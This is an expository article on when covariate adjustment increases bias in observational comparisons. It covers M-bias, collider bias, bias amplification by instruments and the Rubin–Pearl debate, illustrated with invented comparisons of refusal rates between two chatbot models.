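# When covariate adjustment increases bias in observational comparisons

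## Comparing groups that were not formed at random

Covariate adjustment is a method for comparing two groups that already differed. The analyst takes a background variable (a covariate), such as age in a medical study, and compares the groups within each level of it by stratifying, matching, weighting or including the variable in a regression. Researchers depend on adjustment in observational studies, where nobody assigned people to groups at random. Adjustment usually reduces bias, but adjusting for some variables increases it. Statisticians have known of examples since at least 1986, and they still disagree about how much the problem matters in practice.

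AI chatbot logs provide a simple example of the problem. Suppose a company offers two language models, an older one (O) and a newer one (N), and that N refused 8.6% of the prompts it received while O refused 4.3%. Different people sent different prompts to each model. If security researchers mostly use N while people who want help with cover letters stay with O, N could have the higher refusal rate even if it would refuse less often than O when given the same prompts.

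*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) includes a raw comparison of this sort. It labelled 450 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and reported refusals in 36.0% of the GPT-3.5 conversations and 27.2% of the GPT-4 ones (p = 0.049). The labelled set over-represents refusals, so neither figure is an overall refusal rate. The gap may come from the models or from what each model's users asked for, and we can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

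### The quantity to estimate

An analyst can calculate directly from the log, without adjustment, how often each model's own users ran into a refusal. This is the right measure for someone who wants to know what customers experienced. It is easily confused with the target quantity, which is how much the refusal rates would differ if both models received the same prompts. People generally have the target quantity in mind when they say that one model refuses more than another.

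When an analyst can send the prompts out again, the target is easy to get at. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) took a fixed random sample of 100,000 English, single-turn WildChat prompts and gave it to three open-weight models. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Since every model faced the same sample, a difference in prompts cannot explain the gap. The figures still belong to that sample, which comes from a release of WildChat with the toxic prompts removed, and a nastier pool might put the models in another order. Pools do seem to vary: *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found refusals in about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS, another public chat collection, and in fewer than 1% in WildChat. (The two collections also differ in their models, so that comparison has the very problem at issue.)

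Statisticians make "if both models received the same prompts" precise with potential outcomes. Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, builds the idea from units, treatments and outcomes. In the chatbot case a unit is one prompt at one moment. The treatment T is the model that answers it, with T = 1 for N and T = 0 for O. The outcome Y is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Each prompt then has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result if N answers, and Y(0), the result if O answers. With E for "the average of" and a vertical bar for "among prompts where",

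target = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], whereas the log gives E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0].

Rubin defines a causal effect as a comparison of potential outcomes on a common set of units. The log's two averages run over different prompts, so their difference is not a causal effect under that definition. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) raise the same problem for language model evaluation in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, arguing that when users pick the model, raw comparisons of logged scores mix self-selected populations.

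A language model given near-identical prompts will sometimes refuse and sometimes comply. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses this variation to study refusal as the treatment, with whether the user carries on as the outcome. Because of this variation, Y(1) for a single prompt is better read as a probability of refusal than as a fixed yes or no. The definition of the target doesn't change, because probabilities can be averaged just as well.

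A log holds only one of the two potential outcomes for each prompt, because each prompt was sent to only one of the two models. If nobody can rerun the prompts, perhaps because the model is no longer available or the text is private, the analyst has to estimate the missing outcome from similar prompts sent to the other model. Adjustment is one way to do that, and whether it works depends on what determined which model received each prompt.

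### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram records beliefs about that "why". An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. A path is any route along the arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Three basic shapes make up every path:

- **Common cause** (T ← C → Y): a job in computer security leads a user to pick N and also to ask about malware, which draws refusals.
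- **Chain** (T → length → Y): the choice of model changes the length of the answer, and a longer answer gives a judge more material to score as harmful.
- **Collider** (U₁ → M ← U₂): people join an online AI forum either because they enjoy trying new models or because they work on malware and want advice.

In a chain or a common-cause structure, the two end variables are associated, and adjusting for the middle variable removes that association. Adjusting for a collider, a variable that two others both affect, instead makes its causes dependent. Enjoying new models and working on malware may be unrelated in the population, but a forum member with no interest in new models probably works on malware, since something brought them to the forum. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (Ding and Miratrix, 2014) illustrates this with a lawn sprinkler on a timer. Rain and the sprinkler are unrelated, but anyone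 who sees wet grass on a sunny day will conclude that the sprinkler has run.

A confounder is a common cause of the treatment T and the outcome Y. It makes T and Y vary together even where T has no effect on Y. U stands for causes that are not recorded in the log, and a confounder in U is called an unmeasured confounder.

Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, argue that each framework does something the other does awkwardly. An analyst using potential outcomes can often leave open how the covariates relate to one another, while one using a diagram has to specify those relationships. But the diagram shows what adjusting for a particular variable would do.

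### What adjusting for a confounder achieves

Here are invented counts behind the 8.6% and the 4.3%. A prompt is "sensitive" if it touches on weapons, drugs, malware and the like.

| Prompts | Sent to N | Refused by N | Sent to O | Refused by O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 1,000 | 250 (25%) |
| Ordinary | 6,000 | 60 (1%) | 9,000 | 180 (2%) |
| All | 10,000 | 860 (8.6%) | 10,000 | 430 (4.3%) |

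N refuses less often than O on both sensitive and ordinary prompts. Its overall refusal rate is higher because 40% of its prompts were sensitive, compared with 10% of O's. To adjust for this, the analyst applies the rates within each row to the same mix of prompts. A quarter of all 20,000 prompts are sensitive, so N's adjusted rate is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 1% = 5.75%, and O's is 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 2% = 7.75%. Adjustment therefore changes N's rate from 4.3 points above O's to 2.0 points below it.

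The difference also depends on the mix of prompts. It is −2.6 points on N's own prompts and −1.4 on O's, because N's advantage is larger on sensitive prompts and N received more of them. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017), in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, define the effect separately for the treated group, the control group and the whole population. None of these is correct in general, so the analyst has to say which set of prompts the claim is about.

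This arithmetic assumes that the covariates C suffice to control for confounding. *Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) defines this as the potential outcomes being independent of the treatment within levels of C. In the table, the sensitive prompts sent to N must be no more refusable than the sensitive prompts sent to O. If N's users ask for working exploit code while O's users ask how a virus spreads, the label "sensitive" does not capture the difference and the adjusted figure is still wrong. Each row also needs some prompts sent to each model. If O had received no sensitive prompts, the log would contain nothing to compare N's 20% with.

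### The back-door criterion

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a test that analysts can apply to a diagram to check whether a set of variables is enough to adjust for. A back-door path is a path from T to Y that begins with an arrow pointing into T. Such a path can make T and Y vary together even if T has no effect on Y. A set of variables passes the test if it contains nothing that the treatment can change and if adjusting for it blocks every back-door path. Pearl (2010) notes in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* that adjusting for a set that passes is sufficient to eliminate confounding bias, and that in large samples the result is the same whether the analyst stratifies, matches, weights or runs a regression.

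A variable can be worth adjusting for even if it is not a confounder. Suppose a user's job affects which model she picks (T), and affects whether the model refuses (Y) only through what she types. The log records the text but not her job. Adjusting for the text blocks the path from T back to her job and through the text to Y. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) classes such variables as good controls, along with common causes. In practice, analysts mostly adjust for summaries of a prompt, such as its topic, language or length, and whatever the summaries miss remains in U. When the outcome is the user's own rating of the answer, even adjusting for the full text is not enough, because her tastes can affect both her choice of model and her rating without showing up in the prompt. Jin and Syrgkanis describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model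 known for it and then rates the model's summaries generously.

Applying the criterion requires a diagram. VanderWeele points out that this takes complete knowledge of how each covariate relates to every other, which hardly anyone has when there are dozens of logged variables.

### Why adjusting for everything looks safe

Many statisticians have therefore recommended the pretreatment criterion, a rule that needs no diagram and calls for adjusting for every measured variable that was fixed before treatment. Ding and Miratrix quote Paul Rosenbaum, who wrote in 2002 that there is "no reason to avoid adjustment" for a variable describing subjects before treatment. Pearl quotes a stronger statement by Rubin, who in 2009 called avoiding some observed covariates "non-scientific ad hockery".

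The rule has a decent rationale. Any common cause of treatment and outcome must come before the treatment, so adjusting for everything measured earlier catches every measured confounder, even if the analyst doesn't know which variables are confounders. The rule also imitates a randomized experiment. Ding and colleagues trace this idea to William Cochran, who in 1965 (crediting Harold Dorn) told planners of observational studies to ask how they would run the study as a controlled experiment. If prompts were randomly assigned to two models, the two groups of prompts would match on average in topic, length, language and everything else fixed beforehand. According to this argument, an analyst who can't randomize should make the groups match on as much as possible.

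Adjustment only partly imitates randomization, which Rubin says balances covariates "both measured and unmeasured". Randomization removes every arrow into T. Adjustment balances the variables recorded in the log but leaves those arrows in place, so unmeasured variables can still affect which model receives a prompt. In the AI forum example, if a coin flip chose the model, a taste for new models would no longer influence which model answers, and comparing within forum members would do no harm. In a log, that taste still influences the choice, and comparing within forum members creates an association between the taste and malware work. Rubin also says analysts should often reject a dataset if it lacks key covariates, a safeguard that enthusiasts for long covariate lists sometimes skip.

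### Bias and variance

Bias here means error that remains however large the sample is. Variance is the scatter in estimates from one sample to the next, and it shrinks as the sample grows. In the invented log above, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.6 to 5.0 points around the raw difference of 4.3. A log a hundred times larger would narrow that to about 4.2 to 4.4. But if sensitivity is the only confounder, the true difference is −2.0, so the extra data would only make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer.

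Usage logs can mislead people who are used to worrying about small samples. Jin and Syrgkanis contrast estimates from logged outcomes, which have low variance but are biased by how models were chosen, with estimates from a small randomized experiment, which avoid this confounding but have high variance. Where there is no confounding, adjusting for some covariates changes an estimate's variance but not the value it converges to. In that case, Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a cause of the outcome tends to make the estimate more precise, while adjusting for a cause of the treatment tends to make it less precise.

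### Three ways adjustment can fail

Adjustment can increase bias when the variable is a post-treatment variable, a collider, or an instrument or near-instrument.

A post-treatment variable is one that the treatment can change, such as the length of the model's answer. If N produces more harmful material partly because it writes more, comparing only answers of equal length removes part of the effect the analyst set out to measure. The pretreatment criterion excludes these variables, provided the analyst knows which variables came before the treatment.

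The rule does not exclude colliders. Forum membership comes before the prompt and correlates with both which model people use and refusals, so following the rule means adjusting for it. Doing so can create bias where there was none. This is called M-bias because the diagram is shaped like an M, with the two unmeasured causes at the top and the treatment, the collider and the outcome below. Gorbach and colleagues use it as an example of a mistake that people can spot with a diagram but not with the usual advice about covariates.

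An instrument is a variable that affects the treatment, is independent of the unmeasured confounders, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose the company makes N the default for accounts with odd ID numbers. Whether an ID is odd then influences which model answers and has no other connection to refusals. If there are also unmeasured confounders, adjusting for whether the ID is odd tends to increase the bias they cause, which is called bias amplification. Ding and colleagues explain that, once the instrument is held fixed, more of the remaining variation in treatment comes from the confounders. A near-instrument is a confounder that strongly affects the treatment but only weakly affects the outcome. Price tier might be one if it largely determines which model a customer gets but is only weakly related to what the customer asks. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological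 Studies* warns about both.

Pearl observes that an instrument has all the observable features of a confounder. It precedes the treatment, correlates with both the treatment and the outcome, and still correlates with the outcome among units with the same treatment. In a linear model with a continuous treatment and an unobserved confounder, any pattern of data that could arise if the variable were an instrument could also arise if it were a confounder.

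## Theory: how adjusting for a pre-treatment collider creates bias

The smallest diagram that produces M-bias has five variables. One unmeasured cause, U₁, affects the treatment T and a measured covariate M. Another unmeasured cause, U₂, affects M and the outcome Y. U₁ and U₂ are independent, and M affects neither T nor Y. Most analyses also assume that T has no effect on Y, so any difference in Y between the treated and untreated groups is bias.

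In this structure, the raw comparison is unbiased. The only path between T and Y is T ← U₁ → M ← U₂ → Y. Two arrows meet at M, which makes it a collider, and a collider blocks a path unless we adjust for it. Treated units tend to have unusual values of U₁, but U₁ is unrelated to U₂, so the treated and untreated groups have the same mix of U₂ and the same outcomes. Adjusting for M compares units within a level of M, where U₁ and U₂ are related, so the groups differ in U₂ and therefore in outcomes.

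Pearl (2009), in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, gives the example of seat-belt use in a study of smoking and lung disease. Wearing a seat belt affects neither smoking nor lung disease, but it reflects a person's attitude to social norms, which may affect smoking, and their attitude to health and safety, which may affect their susceptibility to lung disease.

This example uses invented counts for 4,000 people. Half are conformists, of whom 20% smoke, compared with 40% of the rest. Half are cautious about their health, of whom 5% develop lung disease, compared with 15% of the rest. The two traits are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 1,000 people. Anyone with at least one of the traits wears a seat belt, and nobody else does. The example assumes, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless.

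| People | Smokers | Smokers with disease | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belt wearers | 800 | 60 (7.5%) | 2,200 | 190 (8.6%) |
| Non-wearers | 400 | 60 (15%) | 600 | 90 (15%) |
| All | 1,200 | 120 (10%) | 2,800 | 280 (10%) |

The bottom row correctly shows a 10% disease rate in both groups. Among belt wearers, smokers have a lower disease rate than non-smokers because more of them are cautious. A wearer who isn't a conformist must be cautious, and non-conformists smoke more, so 75% of the smokers who wear belts are cautious, compared with 64% of the non-smokers who do. Non-wearers have neither trait, so smokers and non-smokers among them have the same disease rate. Averaging the rates for wearers and non-wearers, weighted by each group's share of the population, gives 9.4% for smokers and 10.2% for non-smokers, so adjustment makes smoking look protective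 even though it has no effect in this example.

A study that recruited only belt wearers would have the same kind of bias even without adjusting for belts in a regression, and the bias would be larger (1.1 points instead of 0.9). Gorbach and colleagues describe a study with this kind of selection, by Zetterstrom and Waernbaum, on whether very preterm birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes. The study excluded diabetic mothers. A mother's social circumstances may affect both her diabetes and preterm birth, while her genes may affect both her diabetes and her child's.

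### The dispute between Rubin and Pearl

In a 2008 letter to *Statistics in Medicine*, Ian Shrier asked whether propensity-score methods, which adjust for the estimated probability of treatment given the covariates, could leave more bias than no adjustment at all. According to Pearl, Rubin replied that the example and the graphs puzzled him. Shrier, Arvid Sjölander and Pearl then each sent a letter explaining M-bias. Rubin rejected all three in the reply that contains his charge of "ad hockery".

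Pearl chose seat belts because Rubin had adjusted for them. They come first in a table of covariates in Rubin's 2007 account of the US tobacco litigation. Pearl thinks several other covariates in the table have the same problem, including club membership, home ownership and self-reported arthritis. He also names Rosenbaum as one of many researchers who recommend adjusting for everything and seem unaware that doing so can create bias.

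Pearl's report gives Rubin's replies mostly in quotations that Pearl, his opponent, chose, but the arguments are clear enough. Rubin argued that it would be silly to leave gender out of an observational study. Pearl answered that gender is a poor test because in most studies nothing else in the diagram causes it, so it can't be a collider. Rubin also thought M-bias was very rare, like "trying to balance a multidimensional cone on its tip". Pearl argued that the bias follows from the arrows in the diagram and doesn't require finely tuned numbers. His example is two fair coins and a bell that rings with probability 0.75 when they match. Anyone who knows about coins can assume without data that the two are independent, and can therefore see that conditioning on the bell would make them dependent. Pearl conceded that an M-structure with no other source of bias may be rare in practice, but claimed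 that M-structures are common as parts of larger diagrams.

Rubin also argued that a Bayesian conditions on everything observed. Pearl replied that Bayesians are supposed to use prior knowledge, which includes knowing that some adjustments introduce bias. In an M-structure, the data identify the average effect for the whole population but not the effect within each level of M. An analyst who estimates the effect within each level and averages the results therefore gets a biased estimate of the population effect, which the raw comparison estimates correctly.

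The statistician Andrew Gelman took Rubin's side on this point in a blog post, *More on Pearl's and Rubin's frameworks for causal inference*. He argued that if the data identify the average effect, the uncertainties in the separate groups should cancel when the analyst combines them, and that if they don't, the model needs additional prior information. With ordinary stratification, the errors in the seat-belt table don't cancel, since they are −1.1 points among wearers and zero among non-wearers. A Bayesian model that represented conformity and caution as independent unknowns would get the right answer. That independence is the information Pearl's diagram adds, so Gelman and Pearl disagree less here than the tone of the exchange suggests.

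Gelman has another objection that is harder to answer. In *Causality and Statistical Learning* (2010), he argues that social science has almost no true zeroes, because anything that could plausibly have an effect will have one that isn't exactly zero. He allows exceptions for independence that comes from a study's design, for some cases in genetics, and for information a person doesn't have. He makes this argument against software that tries to learn causal diagrams from data, and he doesn't mention M-bias by name. The argument still applies, because an M-structure needs exact zeroes between U₁ and U₂, between M and T, and between M and Y. In the same review, he warns that analysts who work without a formal structure risk mistakes when choosing which pre-treatment variables to adjust for, which is close to Pearl's complaint.

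### The size of the bias in a linear model

An example shows that the bias can exist, but the practical question is how large it gets. Ding and Miratrix worked this out for a linear model in which every variable has mean 0 and variance 1:

T = aU₁ + noise

M = bU₁ + cU₂ + noise

Y = dU₂ + noise

Because of the scaling, a, b, c and d are the correlations along the four arrows. T does not appear in the equation for Y, so its true effect is zero.

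An analyst who adjusts for M regresses Y on T and M together. Least squares gives a coefficient on T that depends only on the three correlations among the measured variables:

coefficient on T = (r_TY − r_TM × r_MY) / (1 − r_TM²)

T and M have only U₁ in common, so r_TM = ab. M and Y have only U₂ in common, so r_MY = cd. T and Y have nothing in common, so r_TY = 0, which is also what the analyst would find without adjusting. Substituting gives

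adjusted bias = −abcd / (1 − (ab)²).

The bias, in standard deviations of Y per standard deviation of T, is −0.0016 if all four coefficients are 0.2, −0.0082 if they are 0.3, and about −0.149 if they are 0.6.

The M-bias is usually small because it passes through four links, each of which transmits only a fraction of the association. Halving every coefficient divides their product by 16. An ordinary confounder creates bias through only two links. If both have coefficients of 0.3, omitting the confounder produces a bias of 0.09, eleven times the M-bias when all four links have coefficients of 0.3. For its 95% margin of error to shrink to the size of the M-bias, a study would need roughly 1.5 million observations if every coefficient were 0.2, but only about 170 if every coefficient were 0.6.

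M-bias can be large in extreme cases. Suppose T equals U₁, Y equals U₂, and M is their rescaled sum. Adjusting for M then gives a coefficient of −1 between two independent variables. Ding and Miratrix regard such near-deterministic cases as rare in social science, and suggest that Pearl takes M-bias more seriously because he doesn't rule them out. They also repeat his point that the denominator of the bias formula shrinks as M becomes more closely tied to the treatment. For a given product abcd, a collider that predicts T well therefore creates more bias than one that predicts Y well.

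Whether the bias counts as small is a judgment. Ding and Miratrix set a = b and c = d, and compare the bias with one-twentieth of the smaller of a and c. They report that almost the whole area where a and c are both below 0.5 meets this standard. By their formula the share is about four-fifths, and where all four coefficients equal 0.5 the bias is 0.067, well over the standard's limit of 0.025. In *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment*, Ding and Miratrix (2015) grant that adjustment induces bias in an exact M-structure, which has no bias before adjustment. They maintain that the induced bias is generally small, but admit that no complete standard exists for measuring this.

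### When the M-structure is only approximate

Ding and Miratrix's case for adjusting depends largely on what happens when the zeroes are not exact. Their formulas give the following biases when every coefficient in the diagram has magnitude 0.2. All the coefficients are positive except the correlation in the third row.

| Structure | Unadjusted bias | Adjusted bias |
|---|---|---|
| Exact M-structure | 0 | −0.0016 |
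| U₁ and U₂ correlated at +0.2 | 0.0080 | 0.0057 |
| U₁ and U₂ correlated at −0.2 | −0.0080 | −0.0090 |
| U₂ also affects T | 0.0400 | 0.0370 |
| M also affects T and Y | 0.0560 | −0.0017 |

**Correlated causes.** Let ρ be the correlation between U₁ and U₂. The raw comparison now has a bias of adρ, because T and Y are linked through the two causes without going through M. The adjusted bias is

[adρ(1 − b² − c² − bcρ) − abcd] / [1 − (ab + acρ)²],

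which is close to ad(ρ − bc) when the coefficients are small. With everything at 0.2, adjustment leaves 0.714 of the original bias. M carries some information about both causes, so adjusting for it removes part of the confounding, and the M-bias that it adds has the opposite sign and offsets some more.

The formula helps with Gelman's objection because it gives a threshold for how far from zero ρ has to be. When a, b and c are equal and ρ is 0.1, adjusting for M increases the bias only if they exceed about 0.40. The threshold falls to about 0.30 if ρ is 0.05, and to about 0.14 if ρ is 0.01. A tiny correlation therefore isn't enough to make adjustment safe when the links to M are strong. If M has only one of the two causes (b or c is zero), it isn't a collider, and Ding and Miratrix show that adjusting for it never increases the bias in this model.

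The sign of ρ also matters. When ρ is −0.2 and the other coefficients are +0.2, the M-bias has the same sign as the confounding, and adjustment makes the total bias 13% larger. In their discussion of seat belts, Ding and Miratrix assume that all the coefficients are positive. That may be reasonable for seat belts, but an analyst with a different M would have to justify the assumption.

**A direct effect of U₂ on the treatment.** Pearl used the seat-belt example against Rubin, but Ding and Miratrix doubt that its diagram is an exact M-structure, even if the two attitudes are independent. People who are cautious about their health are presumably less likely to smoke, which adds an arrow from caution (U₂) to smoking (T) and makes caution an ordinary unmeasured confounder. If all the coefficients are equal, adjusting for belt use always gives less bias than not adjusting, but the improvement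 is slight because belt use is a weak proxy for caution. When each coefficient is 0.2, adjusting reduces the bias from 0.040 to 0.037.

**Butterfly bias.** If M itself affects both T and Y, it is a confounder and a collider at once, and the diagram looks like a butterfly. Leaving M out avoids M-bias but keeps the confounding, and adjusting for it does the reverse. Let e be the effect of M on T and f its effect on Y. The biases are

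unadjusted: ef + abf + cde

adjusted: −abcd / (1 − (ab + e)²).

The term ef is the direct confounding by M. The other two terms come from U₁, which reaches Y through M, and U₂, which reaches T through M. With every coefficient at 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. A product of two coefficients usually exceeds a product of four, so adjusting for M is usually better. But adjusting can be worse when M is mainly a collider. If a, b, c and d are 0.5 while e and f are only 0.1, the bias is 0.060 without adjustment and −0.071 with it.

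To see how often this happens, Ding and Miratrix compared the bias with and without adjustment over the feasible range of coefficients. When all six coefficients are equal, adjustment gives the smaller bias over 74.9% of that range. Nearly all of the remaining quarter lies where the coefficients are between about −0.41 and −0.71. There the direct confounding term is positive and the two longer terms are negative, so they offset each other, and at −0.5 the raw comparison has no bias. When the coefficients are positive, adjustment gives the larger bias only above about 0.58. With a, b, c and d equal to one another and e equal to f, adjustment gives the smaller bias in 71.2% of the feasible region. These shares depend on which coefficients are set equal, and they are not probabilities, since there is no reason for real studies to be spread evenly over such a region.

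Ding and Miratrix also examined three M-structures that other researchers had proposed and found plausible extra arrows in each. One concerned a class of antidepressants and lung cancer, with coronary artery disease as the collider. In the proposed structure, depression affects both antidepressant use and coronary artery disease, and smoking affects both coronary artery disease and lung cancer. Depression probably affects smoking too, so the two causes are unlikely to be independent. In another, on how teachers' methods affect pupils' reading, the collider was the teacher's knowledge of reading, which could easily affect both the methods and the results. Three examples can't establish that exact M-structures are rare, but they suggest that researchers who look for one have trouble finding it.

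### Yes-or-no variables

Treatments are often binary, like the choice between two language models. Ding and Miratrix handle this by supposing that a unit receives T = 1 when an underlying, normally distributed score passes a threshold. The outcome stays continuous. If U₁ and U₂ are independent, then

adjusted bias = −abcd × η / (1 − (ab)² × φ × η),

where φ is the height of the normal curve at the threshold, and η is φ divided by the product of the treated and untreated shares. (For correlated causes, the preprint prints a version with an extra ρ in the denominator, which its own derivation does not produce.) With half the units treated, η is about 1.6, and the bias is −0.0026 when all four coefficients are 0.2 and −0.225 when they are 0.6. These figures are larger than the earlier ones because going from T = 0 to T = 1 covers two standard deviations of an evenly split treatment. Per standard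 deviation they are slightly smaller. For the butterfly diagram with half the units treated, a = b = c = d and e = f, adjustment wins in 74.4% of the region.

Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, drop linearity and make every variable binary, including the outcome. Looking at a single level of the collider can then make its two causes either negatively or positively related. Let p₁₁ be the probability of that level when both causes are present, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the probabilities when only one is, and p₀₀ the probability when neither is. Within that level, the odds ratio between the causes, which is 1 for unrelated variables, becomes

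(p₀₀ × p₁₁) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁).

If two causes of selection are unrelated in the population, their odds ratio among those selected stays at 1 only if their joint effect on the probability of selection is exactly the product of their separate effects. In an example adapted from Joseph Berkson's 1946 paper on hospital samples, diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder are unrelated among 10 million people. Diabetes alone multiplies the chance of entering the hospital sample by 1.4, and gallbladder disease alone by 1.1, but having both multiplies it by 2.3, when the product would be 1.5. The two diseases are therefore positively related in the hospital sample, with an odds ratio of 1.5, instead of showing the more familiar negative relation.

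An example with 100 party guests shows the usual negative relation. Half ate tainted food and, independently, a tenth had flu. If either one always causes a fever and nothing else does, then among the feverish guests flu is 90 percentage points less common in those who ate the food than in those who didn't. If a fifth of the guests with neither cause also had a fever, the gap would be 26 points. So collider bias is worst when the two causes fully account for M (here, fever), and it is weaker when M can take the same value for other reasons.

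For a full M-structure, Nguyen and colleagues show that the bias within a level of M is again a product of the difference that U₁ makes to the probability of U₂ within that level, the effect of U₁ on T, the effect of U₂ on Y, and the variance of U₁ divided by the variance of T, both within that level. We can check this with the belt wearers in the seat-belt table. Among them, half of the conformists and all of the non-conformists are cautious, a difference of −0.5. Conformity changes the smoking rate by −0.2, and caution changes the disease rate by −0.1. The variance ratio is 1.14, and −0.5 × −0.2 × −0.1 × 1.14 gives −0.0114, the 1.1-point error in the table. The error is modest despite the strong dependence between conformity and caution among belt wearers, because the effects of conformity on smoking and of caution on disease are weak.

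An analyst who enters M in a linear regression, instead of looking at one level of M, gets a combination of the biases at the two levels, and the sign of this combined bias is easier to predict. If U₁ and U₂ each make M more likely, whatever the value of the other, adjustment always makes U₁ and U₂ negatively related, even when they would be positively related at one level of M. Nguyen and colleagues exclude structures in which M is also a confounder, so their results include no counterpart to the butterfly comparison.

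Binary variables also permit patterns that a linear model can't represent. Gorbach and colleagues give an extreme example in which M is 1 when exactly one of U₁ and U₂ is 1, so each unmeasured cause raises or lowers M depending on the other. U₁ changes the probability of treatment from 10% to 90%, and U₂ determines whether the treatment mostly helps or mostly harms. The true average effect is 0.16, and the estimate after adjusting for M is 0.06. (The article prints both with a minus sign, but its equations give positive values.) Adjustment therefore removes more than half of the true effect, which is a serious error, but it took very strong links and an unusual rule for M to produce it. Gorbach and colleagues think the numerical work so far, including simulations by Liu and colleagues, suggests that M-bias is seldom a serious problem without strong dependence and non-linear relations.

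### What the algebra settles

The answer to Shrier's question is yes, because adjusting for a variable fixed before treatment can create bias where there was none. Rubin's unconditional rule is therefore wrong as a statement about all possible studies, but it works better as practical advice. In linear models with modest links, adjusting for a collider usually does much less harm than leaving out a confounder of similar strength, so a variable that might well be a confounder is usually worth including. Pearl's warning matters most for a variable that plainly affects neither treatment nor outcome but shares strong causes with each.

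An analyst cannot tell from the data which of these situations applies. Suppose M correlates at 0.36 with both T and Y, while T and Y are uncorrelated. An M-structure with all four coefficients at 0.6 produces these correlations, in which case T has no effect and adjusting for M creates a bias of −0.149. An ordinary confounder also produces them if M raises T by 0.36 and Y by 0.41, while T lowers Y by 0.149. In that case the adjusted estimate is correct and the unadjusted estimate of zero is wrong. If the variables are normally distributed and linearly related, the two models fit a sample of any size equally well. In the seat belt example, background knowledge rules out confounding by belt use, because belts don't affect lungs. It is much less useful for judging whether conformists are also more cautious, and the sign and size of that correlation determine whether adjusting for belt use makes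 the estimate better or worse.

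## Theory: how adjusting for a cause of treatment enlarges existing bias

Unlike M-bias, bias amplification starts from a comparison that an unmeasured confounder has already biased. Economists were the first to show that adjusting for an instrument increases that bias. *Do Instrumental Variables Belong in Propensity Scores?* (Bhattacharya and Vogt, 2007) describes a related earlier finding by Heckman and Navarro-Lozano, who reported in 2004 that adding a variable strongly related to treatment but weakly related to the outcome generally increases the bias from a missing confounder. Ding and colleagues trace the proof for linear models to a 2006 technical report by Jeffrey Wooldridge, published a decade later as *Should instrumental variables be used as matching variables?* (Wooldridge, 2016). Bhattacharya and Vogt reached the result independently. In a 2010 note, Pearl gave a short derivation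 and then considered what happens if the variable also has a small effect on the outcome.

The result contradicted what many analysts were doing. Of twenty recent medical articles using propensity scores that Bhattacharya and Vogt examined, sixteen mentioned choosing covariates because they predicted treatment, and only seven because they predicted the outcome. In economics, the counts were nine and eleven. A 2007 tutorial in a leading medical journal had recommended concentrating on variables that differ between the groups and worrying little about whether they relate to the outcome. If an important confounder is missing, following that advice means favouring the covariates that most amplify the resulting bias.

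### The linear result

Suppose the company with two models varies at random how prominently each account's menu displays the newer one, N. The units are now accounts, and T is the share of an account's prompts that N answers. Z is the prominence of N in the menu, U is an unrecorded interest in malware, and Y is how often the account runs into refusals. Z and U are independent, and every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Writing α for effects on T, β for effects on Y and τ for the true effect of T on Y,

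T = α_Z Z + α_U U + noise

Y = τT + β_U U + noise.

The raw comparison regresses Y on T alone. Its coefficient is the correlation between T and Y, which is τ + α_U β_U, so the unadjusted bias is α_U β_U.

To adjust for Z, the analyst regresses Y on T and Z together. The least-squares formula used for M-bias gives the coefficient on T, with Z in place of the collider:

coefficient on T = (r_TY − r_TZ × r_ZY) / (1 − r_TZ²)

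The correlation between Z and T is α_Z. Z reaches Y only through T, so the correlation between Z and Y is α_Z τ. The numerator is therefore τ + α_U β_U − α_Z² τ, and the coefficient is τ + α_U β_U / (1 − α_Z²). Subtracting the true effect leaves

adjusted bias = α_U β_U / (1 − α_Z²).

The denominator is less than 1 whenever Z affects T, so adjustment increases the bias in this model whatever the signs of the coefficients. With α_U = β_U = 0.3 and α_Z = 0.8, the bias rises from 0.09 to 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25. The multiplier rises steeply with the strength of the instrument, from 1.04 when α_Z is 0.2 to 1.33 at 0.5, 2.78 at 0.8 and 5.26 at 0.9.

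If there is no unmeasured confounder, the unadjusted bias is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. Middleton, Scott and colleagues (2016) use this fact in *Bias Amplification and Bias Unmasking* to distinguish amplifiers from colliders.

Amplification can also reverse the sign of an estimate. Suppose τ is −0.2, so N reduces refusals. The raw comparison gives −0.11, which is too small in magnitude but has the correct sign. Adjusting for Z gives +0.05. An analyst who sees this reversal will usually conclude that the covariate was a confounder and trust the adjusted estimate. Pearl points out that adjusting for an instrument can also cause the reversal.

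### Why the bias grows

Bhattacharya and Vogt explain the result by dividing the variation in treatment into "good" and "bad" variation. Some accounts use N heavily because the menu promotes it, and this variation is good because it is unrelated to how likely their prompts are to be refused. Other accounts use N because their owners work on malware, and this variation is bad. The raw comparison uses both kinds. Comparing only accounts with the same menu discards much of the good variation and keeps all of the bad.

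In the worked example, Z accounts for 64% of the variance of T, U for 9%, and other harmless causes for the remaining 27%. Holding Z fixed removes the 64%, so U then accounts for a quarter (9/36) of the variance that remains.

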